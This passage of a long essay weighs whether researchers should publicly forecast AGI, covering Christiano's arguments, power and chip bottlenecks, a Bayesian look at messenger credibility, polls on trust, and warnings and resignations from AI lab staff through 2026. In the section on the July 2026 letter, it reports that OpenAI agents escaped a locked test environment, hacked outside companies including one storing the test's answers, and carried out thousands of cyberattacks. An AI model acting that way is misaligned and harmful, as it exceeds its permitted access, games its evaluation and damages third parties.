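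Some readers doubted that any time would be regained later. One argued that experience with agents would accumulate, so developers who started early would build better ones when stronger models arrived. Christiano had heard this momentum argument before. He thought that both theory and the previous ten years of AI pointed the other way, but admitted that the issue was not straightforward. Another reader noted that the whole exchange assumes people will be alive to use the half day, which they won't be if the next big jump in AI kills everyone.

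### Whether policy responds more than investment

For a researcher deciding whether to speak out, Christiano's most important claim is that an extra voice affects policy more than investment. He thought that the policies of governments and AI companies were more sensitive "to consensus and clarity", while investment was already running into limits. One reason to believe him is that a single fund can pay for a lab that everyone else considers foolish, whereas a law needs the support of hundreds of legislators, who want to know that experts agree. A tenth scientist's warning may therefore help a legislator win a vote even if it matters little to investors who believed the first.

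The claim is weaker than it looks, because a government that takes AGI seriously may race instead of slowing down. American national security specialists were divided between the two. A researcher who strengthens the consensus that AGI is near could encourage either response. Christiano was writing about evidence of what AI can do, including dangerous abilities, which gives officials a fairly direct reason for caution. A predicted date for AGI gives them much less reason for caution if it comes without an explanation of the danger.

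People inside AI companies may also respond more than he expected. In an online discussion about hype, one participant guessed that heavy media coverage of GPT-3 had probably made it much easier for staff at Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, to get funding and support for training PaLM, a large language model. The guess is plausible because engineers may already know what a model can do when the executives who control their budget do not. Publicity can therefore speed up a company that is already competing to build AI.

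Another reader worried that labs would compete for the best score on ARC Evals' tests, and suggested publishing only the highest score on each task, without naming the model. The team replied that it had published only how many agents completed each task, which also made models harder to compare. Forecasts don't have quite this problem because they give labs no score to compete over, but they can still affect what each company expects of its rivals. One commenter pointed out that it is hard to say what would have happened anyway when every lab builds something because it expects the others to.

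A reader who mostly supported secrecy offered a point in Christiano's favor. Some people in AI safety had foreseen agents such as AutoGPT, which prompts a language model repeatedly to pursue a goal, but many of their colleagues were surprised. Meanwhile, developers were discussing such systems openly. When developers already have the information, silence mostly keeps it from the people who would use it for safety.

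### What held AI back in 2026

If Christiano was right about diminishing returns, a large rise in spending should produce a much smaller rise in what companies can build. Forecasts by the International Energy Agency (IEA) offer a rough test. According to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), five technology companies were investing more, largely in data centres, than the whole world invested in oil and gas production. Yet the agency's main forecast of data centres' electricity demand up to 2030 was close to its 2025 forecast, because it expected shortages of energy equipment and advanced technology to hold back construction in the near term.

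The forecast is for electricity, and newer chips do more computing per unit of power, so computing capacity may grow faster than the forecast suggests. AI was also still expanding quickly. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The shortages did not stop AI from growing, but they limited how much faster it could grow with more money.

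The waiting times are long compared with many AGI forecasts. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's findings, lists waits of one to two years for high-end memory chips, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines. Manufacturers were reluctant to add much capacity, so the queues were unlikely to shorten soon. To avoid waiting for the grid, developers had proposed 70 gigawatts of power plants at their own data centres, but they were building only 5.6. An investor who ordered a gas turbine after reading a researcher's forecast in December 2026 would receive it around the end of 2031. If AGI arrives by 2029, as Hassabis expected, the turbine will come too late to speed up its development, so the people with the shortest timelines have the least reason to fear this kind of acceleration.

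Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, reported that American developers faced a shortfall through 2028 of about a third of the electricity needed to run the chips that Morgan Stanley expected manufacturers to sell. Builders had not yet broken ground on half of the large data centres announced for 2026. Scarcity had also raised prices, and top electricians were earning $750,000 a year. Some of the money that enthusiasm brings into AI therefore goes to paying the same electricians more.

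Companies that had never built a data centre planned almost half of the new American capacity. One of them, SB Energy, had contracts for 8.8 gigawatts of projects but no data centre in operation. The boom had drawn in newcomers, as the researchers who kept quiet had feared, but many had yet to add any computing power.

By the autumn, however, money was becoming scarce again. Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*, described growing fear and exasperation among lenders. On 9 November Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reported that some banks had within days become reluctant to finance further deals, even those guaranteed by companies such as Google and Anthropic. The main index of American technology shares had just lost $2.5 trillion in a single day. Goldman Sachs still expected the largest data centre companies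 to borrow $420 billion in 2027, up from $250 billion in 2026, so they needed lenders' confidence even more.

This weakens the case that enthusiasm no longer matters. Diminishing returns depend on what is scarce, and if money runs short before chips and power do, someone who restores investors' confidence could speed up construction again. A safety researcher's forecast probably wouldn't restore it, though. The lenders worried that they had lent too much to one industry, that projects might not earn enough cash to repay the loans, and that customers might cancel contracts. A predicted date for AGI doesn't resolve any of these worries. Shareholders might care more about the forecast, because they profit more than lenders if AI turns out to be enormously valuable.

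### Where an extra voice could still matter

Someone newly convinced that AGI is worth pursuing can speed up AI most by bringing something the labs lack. Another American investor would bring money, but the labs are waiting for electricity. A country with idle power stations, or a company with thousands of chips running other software, could add computing power much sooner if its leaders were convinced.

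China is the most important candidate because it has plenty of electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, reported that China's huge expansion of power generation could help it narrow the gap with the United States. But electricity alone isn't enough, as a comparison of data centres shows. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, for the research group Epoch AI. They counted and measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much power each building could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside.

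Cottier and Bye estimated that the Huawei Horinger site had as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common standard of comparison. That was about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, when Cottier and Bye still expect it to be far behind.

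The cause is a shortage of good chips, which American export controls have made worse. More enthusiasm about AGI could not fix it quickly. Somala and Bye (2026) concluded in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei was unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030, despite large improvements. Huawei's main limit in 2026 was high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips quickly. Epoch AI estimated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

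A Chinese leader who became convinced that AGI was near could still pay for more memory and chip factories. The factories would do little to speed up AI in 2027 but might do a great deal in the 2030s. Christiano expected that time lost to this kind of investment would never be regained. The danger is greatest if AGI is further away than the lab leaders think, since the factories would then have time to speed up its development. It is unclear whether an American or British safety researcher could prompt such investment, as Chinese officials had their own advisers urging them to race.

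Western governments also have powers they haven't fully used. They can't manufacture gas turbines any faster than companies can, but they can approve power lines, open public land to builders or overrule local bans. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reported on 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts and identified power grids, more than chips, as the bottleneck. Anthropic had also asked the US government for 50 gigawatts in 2025, and an official who doubted the company's forecast might become more willing to help after hearing it from an independent scientist. By persuading that official, one more voice could have a larger effect than anything an investor could now add.

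The same official could also slow construction down. Bryant described developers facing local opposition, delayed permits and outright bans on building by late 2026, and Reuters reported that the American midterm results had made lenders more anxious about oversight of data centres. Neither Bryant nor Reuters attributes this pressure to fear of AGI, so it only partly supports Christiano's claim about policy. But it does show that governments can hold AI back even when investors want to go faster. What a researcher tells an official about the danger and how to respond to it may therefore matter more than the date.

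## Whether outside voices add independent credibility

The finance minister who saw Altman's claim as advertising might still believe a scientist who told her the same thing. A statement is good evidence only if the speaker would have been much less likely to make it if it were false, and that is more likely to be true of a scientist with nothing to sell than of a chief executive who needs investors.

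### The same sentence from two speakers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how large the difference can be. The rule is simplest with odds, so a 20% chance becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25. A listener multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if it were true, divided by the probability that the speaker would make it if it were false.

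Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near. She believes a chief executive would announce it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.7 if it were false. The ratio is about 1.29, so his announcement raises her odds from 0.25 to 0.32, or a 24% chance. An outside researcher then says the same thing, which the minister thinks he would do with probability 0.6 if AGI were near and only 0.1 if it weren't. This ratio is 6, so her estimate rises to about 66%. The researcher's statement alone would have brought her to 60%, so the chief executive's announcement added only about 6 percentage points.

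| What the minister hears | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if it isn't | Ratio | Change in her belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive says AGI is near | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | 20% to 24% |
| The outsider then agrees, from separate evidence | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 24% to 66% |
| The outsider then agrees, largely repeating the labs' data | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 24% to 33% |
| The outsider then says nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 24% to 12.5% |

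The ratio falls to 1.5 when the researcher mostly repeats the labs' own data. If those data are misleading, the researcher might well say that AGI is near even if it isn't. The minister ends up about 33% confident that AGI is near, half as confident as she would be if the researcher had separate evidence.

The last row shows a drawback of restraint. A minister who expects worried researchers to speak up will take their silence as a sign that they aren't worried, and her belief falls by almost half. If she knows they are keeping quiet on purpose, she can infer much less from their silence, but she will know this only if somebody has told her.

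These probabilities are invented, and people disagree about what the real ones should be. Some think 0.7 is too high for a chief executive, because a company that promises AGI and fails to deliver will lose its investors' trust. If the figure were 0.3, his announcement would raise the minister's belief to 43%. Others think a lab that could go bankrupt without new funding will say AGI is close whatever its leaders believe. The setting also matters, since Anthropic had more to lose from an exaggeration in its securities filing than Altman did from one on his blog.

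*AGI Hype* gives another reason to discount the labs' claims. If governments prepare for AGI and it never comes, AI companies get to sell ordinary AI under loose rules, because officials have spent their effort on the wrong problem. If AGI does come, nobody can tell what it will mean for the companies. Talking up AGI therefore helps them in the first case and has no clear downside in the second. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, makes a similar argument about claims of danger. He writes that cigarette companies delayed regulation by asking for more research into known harms, whereas AI companies flood the public with warnings about possible future ones.

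A company usually has something to lose by admitting that its product could kill people, so a warning may be better evidence than a forecast from the same chief executive. Senator Bernie Sanders used the labs' warnings as evidence in September 2026, when Common Dreams quoted him arguing for federal action because the people building AI "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". But in Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, called such talk "part fundraising" and partly a way for the companies to justify their existence. If warnings of extinction were reliably good for business, though, one would expect more technology companies to issue them. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven.

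### Whom people say they trust

Americans trust independent scientists more than AI executives, though pollsters seldom ask about both in the same way. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) provides the most direct comparison. In late May, the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,501 adults whom they trusted to make decisions about AI. They trusted independent scientists more than any other group, with 54% of respondents answering "a lot" or "some", compared with 47% for the general public and 36% for Congress. Only 13% trusted AI company chief executives "a lot", and 34% did not trust them at all.

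The published figures don't include the share of people who trusted chief executives "some", so 54% and 13% aren't comparable. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 21% had some, for a total of 24%. The two polls asked different questions, but roughly twice as many people seem to trust scientists as executives.

Individual executives did no better. A CNBC poll asked 1,088 people whether they trusted nine AI leaders to act responsibly. A majority distrusted each leader, from 65% for Nadella to 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir, a data analysis company (Lahiri, *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, 2026). About 75% distrusted Amodei, although he had warned about AI's dangers more than most of the others. The distrust also predates most of the leaders' forecasts. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that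 in August 2023, 82% of voters said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI.

In a May poll (CBS News, 2026), 78% of respondents said AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power. Yet 71% also said the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so many people must believe both. Someone who believes both may not think a chief executive is lying about AGI, but will see a reason for him to exaggerate.

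Scientists' advantage has limits. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, which uses a national panel surveyed between 2023 and 2025, found that Americans saw AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general. This was mainly because they believed AI science was causing unintended consequences. A safety researcher who introduces herself as an AI scientist may face some of the same suspicion. Democrats and Republicans also differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, even though AI itself is not a polarised subject, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026).

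The people who know most about AI can also be hard to persuade. Bryson Gillette scored the adults in its 2025 survey on their knowledge of what AI could already do. Respondents as a whole trusted university researchers and international bodies most for guidance on AI safety, but a fifth trusted nobody, and that share was 26% in the most knowledgeable group. The least knowledgeable group trusted company executives and engineers as much as researchers, so outside voices had no special credibility with them.

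None of these pollsters asked whose forecast of AGI people would believe. Someone can distrust Amodei to make decisions about AI and still think he knows when AGI will arrive. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in AI company leaders and 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% must have given both answers. These respondents may have learned of the danger from other people, or they may have found the companies' warnings convincing because they expected companies to play the danger down.

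### Changing only the messenger

A better test would give people the same warning but attribute it to different sources. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran an experiment of this kind on 2,142 Americans. They randomly assigned each person to a control group or to one of four short texts, which described either AI's environmental benefits or its environmental harms and attributed the information to either a scientist or a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

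Almost all the difference in ratings came from the content. The negative text lowered ratings by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from the news. The positive text raised them by 20.4 and 20.7 points, respectively. Of the many other outcomes, the messenger clearly affected only whether people wanted a refrigerator with AI, and that could easily be chance. Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier home heating experiment by Hafner and colleagues (2019), which tested four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness. People's choices changed with the wording but not with the messenger.

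Brodeur and colleagues' experiment shows that an academic title adds little when the alternative is a neutral reporter. Neither messenger had anything to gain, and the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so readers had no strong reason to discount either one. The experiment did not test a text from a company selling AI, so it is weaker evidence against the independent-credibility reply than it first appears.

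Other recent experiments don't fill that gap. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labelling a comment as written by a person or an AI affected how readers judged its reasoning, even among people who used AI often. This is evidence that a source can change how people judge an argument, but the labels identified authorship, not self-interest. Social Change Lab's randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026, described in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, compared how different AI harms affected people's willingness to act.

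The classic experiment is much older but surprisingly close to the AGI case. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss (1951) gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, about whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, was attributed to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. Across four topics, the articles changed more opinions when students trusted the source. Four weeks later, the trusted sources' advantage had disappeared. Students still remembered the arguments but apparently no longer connected them with their sources.

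If that applies to AGI, a minister who dismisses Altman's forecast as advertising in January may find it plausible by March. Outsiders would then add less than the table suggests, and more people would believe the lab leaders' claims than first reactions imply.

Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) found in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* that a convicted criminal was much more persuasive when he argued against his own interest, for giving the courts more power, than when he argued for giving them less. A chief executive who asks for strict rules on his own company might gain credibility in the same way, unless listeners think the rules would hurt his competitors more.

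### How independent outsiders are

The ratio of 6 for an outsider holds only if the outsider has separate evidence and no strong reason to exaggerate. Safety researchers often have close ties to the labs. Some have friends who work there, as Grace observed, and some share the labs' funders. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic and also donated to AI safety groups. A sceptical official who learns of the connection will probably trust the groups' warnings less, though it doesn't make them false. Pollsters can have the same problem. The Washington AI Network released its survey on the day of its annual gala, whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia.

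Former employees have often seen evidence that outsiders can't check. They may also own shares in the lab, or have learned about timelines from the same colleagues whose forecasts they seem to confirm. Current employees are less free to speak. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind said that large companies let staff give interviews only if they trust them not to cause embarrassing headlines, and that press offices often insist on the right to edit podcasts. The researcher advised listeners to assume that anyone who represents a large company in public isn't saying everything they think.

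Outside experts can avoid relying on the labs' money more easily than on their data. Most of the evidence that AI is improving quickly comes from models that the labs built, and often from the labs' own tests. METR can run its own tests, which is much better than repeating a company's figures, but it needs the company's permission to examine an unreleased model. A professor who reads Anthropic's results and announces that AGI is near may be honest and still give the minister very little new evidence.

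Outsiders can also have motives. Someone who runs a charity that warns about AGI, or has written a book about it, will attract more donors and readers if people are alarmed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reply that they and others were warning about smarter-than-human AI years before the labs existed, with no corporate incentive. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, they write that they advised Altman and Musk against founding OpenAI, and Amodei against his push to make models larger.

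This history makes it hard to argue that the labs invented the danger to sell their products, but it is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. Someone who thought AI was dangerous long before anyone could build it would probably still think so in 2026 even if AGI were thirty years away. A person who changes their mind provides better evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, used to think general AI was decades away. He shortened his estimate when he left Google in 2023, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

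Readers can also easily count the same evidence twice. If two outsiders had separate evidence, each with a ratio of 6, they would raise the minister's estimate from 24% to 92%. If one were only repeating the other, her estimate should stop at 66%. Lichtenberg describes how readers can make this mistake on a large scale. In an information cascade, people see that many others have endorsed a claim and copy them instead of relying on their own judgement, which makes the support look even stronger to the next person. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one. In September 2026 a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, reached far more people than Hinton's warning had, but its reach isn't a reason to think Coxon had better evidence.

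### When Hinton has already said it

A less famous researcher may wonder what they can add once a Nobel laureate has warned the public. The DeepMind researcher raised this doubt in an online discussion about whether lab staff should call for a halt to AI development. He was sceptical that a few safety researchers would make a difference when people like Hinton were already speaking out and the heads of the labs weren't asking anyone to stop them. He would have been shocked if more than 50 of the labs' thousands of employees agreed to join.

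His critic replied that what they said would matter as much as who they were. A lab employee who says that AI is very risky could still think the labs have the risk under control, but one who says "please shut everyone down including me" could not. The critic had heard that elected officials noticed when the call for a shutdown was missing, and that they concluded the labs didn't really mean their warnings.

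The officials reason like the minister in the last row of the table. If people at the labs truly feared extinction, some of them would probably beg for a halt, so the lack of such pleas is evidence that they aren't very afraid. Hinton can't correct that impression because he no longer works at a lab. An obscure employee who asks governments to shut down the whole industry could therefore give officials information that a much more famous outsider couldn't.

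The critic also worried about researchers who give cheerful interviews about technical work without mentioning that they would prefer everyone to stop. Listeners may conclude that scientists have the problem under control and that the race is safe. When these researchers don't speak plainly, they are adding their credibility to a more reassuring message rather than staying silent.

The DeepMind researcher thought internal memos could change a lab's culture at less risk. He feared that public statements would make senior managers see safety staff as troublemakers and ignore them on more important decisions. A former OpenAI employee disagreed, having come to think that most people in such organisations watch what everyone else does, so a few who speak honestly can have a large effect.

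Lichtenberg reports that by July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. That is far more people than the researcher's estimate of 50, but they were asking for much less than a shutdown.

### The same credibility works on investors

The independent-credibility reply is a serious problem for anyone who also uses the already-public argument. A researcher who uses both might claim that their forecast can't do any harm, because Altman has already made it, but will do some good, because people don't believe Altman. If people don't believe him, his forecast hasn't yet caused all the investment that a believed one would. An outsider who can persuade a regulator can also persuade an investor or a rival government.

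Speakers can't easily choose who will listen. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the odds researchers gave for human extinction became a question for "lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people" all at once. A public warning reaches more people than a private briefing because anyone who reads the news can see it.

Greater credibility makes both effects larger, so it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each percentage point of added belief does *p* worth of good through caution and *c* worth of harm through competition. A speaker who raises belief by *d* points then has a net effect of *d* × (*p* − *c*). In the example, *d* is about 4 for the chief executive and 42 for the outsider. The outsider's net effect is therefore about ten times the chief executive's, and it is good if *p* is larger than *c* and harmful if *c* is larger.

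The outsider's reputation therefore affects how much the decision to speak matters, but not what the decision should be. A researcher who claims to be credible can still believe that speaking is right only if warnings increase caution more than they increase competition. Christiano made this kind of claim about policy and investment.

In practice, listeners start from different beliefs, which may help. Suppose the head of a rival lab is already 90% sure that AGI is near. An outsider with a ratio of 6 raises this to 98%, a gain of 8 points, compared with 42 points for the minister who began at 24%. If the people who would race are mostly convinced already, and the people who could regulate them mostly aren't, the same credible warning will do more to encourage caution than racing. This argument works well for rival labs but is less convincing for investors, since many of them put money into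 AI without expecting AGI and might put in more if they did.

### Whether warnings move caution more than competition

People who compete in AI also have better private sources than the public. In another online discussion, one participant said he had stopped worrying that announcing AGI milestones would make rivals race harder, because he now expected them to race about as hard as they could anyway. He compared the situation to the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Another participant thought people in the industry and their investors basically knew what was happening, while everyone else could dismiss it as hype until a more credible source confirmed it.

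The public's priorities also favour caution. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten American adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly less than half said the same about competing with China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Voters who come to believe AGI is near therefore seem much more likely to ask for regulation than for a race.

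An outsider can also make a more consistent case for caution than a chief executive. When Amodei says AI could be catastrophic, listeners can see he is still building it, and may decide either that he doesn't mean it or that the sensible response is to build it first. A scientist who refuses to work on more powerful AI and asks others to stop doesn't invite either conclusion.

The first argument against is that governments may not do what voters want. Ortutay and Sanders found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and even leaders of frontier labs were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump still resisted one because he feared that China would gain an advantage. *AGI Hype* argues more generally that fear of AGI often increases support for regulation, but that governments then neglect safety because they see AGI as a strategic asset.

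One of the essay's readers, who believed that AGI was imminent and that everyone should stop building it, said that policymakers and funders seemed to hear the claim that AGI was coming but disregard any conclusion drawn from it. If they do, an outsider's credibility adds weight to the forecast but not to the recommendation.

Competing also takes fewer people than slowing down. One government can start a national project on its own, but an agreement to slow down needs the cooperation of rivals who may not trust one another. Even if a warning makes ten listeners cautious for every one it excites, the excited one may be able to act alone.

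Voters may also care less than the polls imply. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. A credible warning about AGI could therefore leave most voters unmoved but still interest the few people who can afford to build it. Supporters of AI development also trust some outsiders. In Bryson Gillette's survey, university researchers were among the most trusted sources for the 17% of adults most willing to let companies continue developing expert-level AI under existing conditions.

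The evidence for caution is strongest when a speaker explains the danger and asks for something specific, because most of the polls measured that. Very little of it applies to a predicted date for AGI on its own, so researchers who rely mainly on their credibility risk it most by giving only a date.

Researchers could test much of this by giving officials and investors the same AGI forecast from either a chief executive or an independent scientist, with or without a warning, and then asking how much they would spend on building AI and how strictly they would regulate it. Brodeur and colleagues ran a similar experiment about the environment. They found that bad news raised support for regulating AI companies by 5.4 points and lowered support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 6.3. The case for speaking depends on AGI warnings having the same two effects, but participants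 in this experiment had no reason to worry that China would build the technology first.

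## What happened when outsiders and departing staff spoke

If lab leaders had already drawn all the attention that AGI could attract, later warnings from anyone else should have changed very little. Events since 2023 offer a rough test. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn the public, more than a thousand lab employees signed a letter, and Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post that drew over 100 million views. In each case it matters what company leaders had already said, what the new speaker added, who acted on it, and whether investors or rival labs sped up, which was the harm that quiet researchers had feared.

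### Hinton and the extinction statement, May 2023

Lichtenberg reports that Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and that he has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. At the time, Hinton estimated that AI this dangerous was 5 to 20 years away, which was no bolder than Anthropic's and Hassabis's forecasts that spring. But he also brought his reputation, a change of mind, and the fact that he had given up his job.

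In the same month, scientists and company leaders signed the one-sentence statement on extinction that later influenced MIRI. They ranked the danger "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included the heads of the three leading labs, Bill Gates, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Nobody can tell whether a senator who took the statement seriously was listening to Hinton or to Altman.

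Politicians did respond in 2023. Several governments promised to examine the danger, and Schumer asked his guests in the Senate about doomsday. Investment grew too, but ChatGPT had started that boom five months before Hinton spoke. In the two years after its release, the value of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion. Few if any investors are likely to have bought Nvidia shares because of Hinton's warning. Lab leaders had not yet made AGI a familiar topic in 2023, so the response to that year's warnings is weak evidence of whether an outsider can add anything once they have.

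Over the next two years the leaders' forecasts became bolder while some of their warnings faded. Altman had said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct, and in *The Intelligence Age* the only harm he specified was disruption to jobs. Amodei wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". By early 2025 the labs were saying that AGI was coming much more often than they were saying it might kill people. Someone who repeated the warning therefore added more than someone who repeated the forecast.

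### The fear of crying wolf

In 2023, a participant in an online discussion wrote that the campaign to raise awareness of AI's dangers might have been "too successful too soon". Journalists were passing on the message with great urgency, and lay people were concluding that disaster was only a few years off. The writer thought AI that could threaten humanity was probably more than 10 years away, and perhaps more than 20 or 30. If so, 2028 would arrive with no catastrophe, and the politicians who had staked their reputations on the danger would look foolish. People would then be hardest to convince just as the real danger was beginning.

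The writer wanted people to keep talking, but to say plainly that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, to explain why the problem needs work now even if AGI is distant, and not to mistake famous signatures for agreement among AI researchers. This reason for care about timelines has nothing to do with acceleration, so it would hold whatever Altman announced.

Readers disagreed about whether the embarrassment would come. One expected AI to be so impressive by 2033 that nobody would accuse those who had warned about it in 2023 of crying wolf. Another replied that impressive AI would make the embarrassment worse, because people would enjoy the benefits, see no catastrophe and conclude that the worriers had nearly deprived them of something wonderful.

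By late 2026 the first reader looked closer to the truth. AI had improved so quickly that few people could call the alarm of 2023 premature, and some models had begun to misbehave outside the lab. But the writer's concern still applies to anyone who predicts when a catastrophe will happen.

### Warnings between 2023 and 2026

The next few departures got much less attention. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Sutskever left the same month. Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". According to Lichtenberg, the warning drew roughly a million views in 48 hours.

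Long forecasts by former lab employees reached a few politicians. JD Vance, the US vice president, told The New York Times in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway AI progress by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. Ivanka Trump, who held no office, was the best-known political admirer of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*.

Leike's and Sharma's cases are what one would expect if attention were declining. Both were respected insiders who said their employers were falling short, but Sharma, who spoke later, reached fewer people. If the record had ended in the spring of 2026, the already-public argument would have looked fairly strong.

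### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement about AI systems that could soon do AI research themselves. Their employers had already said much the same. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to explicitly call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which stored the answers to the cybersecurity test the agents were taking.

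The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause yet but wanted to be able to have one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

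The letter was closer to a joint statement by the companies than a revolt by worried staff. Amodei signed it, along with several of Anthropic's other founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and that he had already talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development. Officials could therefore learn the labs' views from their leaders, without a letter from employees.

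Most employees didn't sign the open letter. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list from the day of publication, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,300. A count from the evening of publication, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi, compared the signatures with staff listed on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind lab.

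The letter did add common knowledge. Each lab had been saying that it couldn't slow down alone because its rivals wouldn't follow. Now a researcher at OpenAI could see that hundreds of people at Anthropic and Google, including some very senior ones, also wanted the option to slow down. Largely in response to the letter, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chances that the world would handle AI sensibly.

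To get so many names, the organisers had to keep the wording mild. Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter decent "by the standards of 2024" but complained that it still played down the danger. Its opening sentence said that AI could help create a much better future but that this wasn't guaranteed. Soares imagined engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, and who began their joint statement with the better commutes it might bring. The authorities would close such a bridge. thezvi agreed that the sentence was weak but thought a blunter letter would have lost too many signatures. The letter is poor evidence about what a plain warning can do, because its organisers chose not to give one.

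The day after the letter was published, a reporter asked President Trump about the escaped OpenAI model, and he answered, "We're looking at controls." He added that the United States must not restrict its companies so much that it fell behind China. *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026) presents the remark as a reaction to the model, which had carried out more than 17,000 cyberattacks. The letter may also have influenced him, but the only evidence is the timing.

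The Trump administration had also been intervening for two months before the letter appeared. In June Trump signed an order that let the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, if their developers agreed, as Newsday reported. Officials then had Anthropic suspend two of its models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its own, because they were worried about what the models could do.

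On 28 August, one month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. This shows how little a request for future tools restrains anyone in the meantime, though it doesn't contradict the letter, since nobody had promised to slow down.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was one of the 533 Anthropic employees on the July list. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he resigned and explained why on X. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, most of it at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. He was not famous or senior, and he had not worked on safety.

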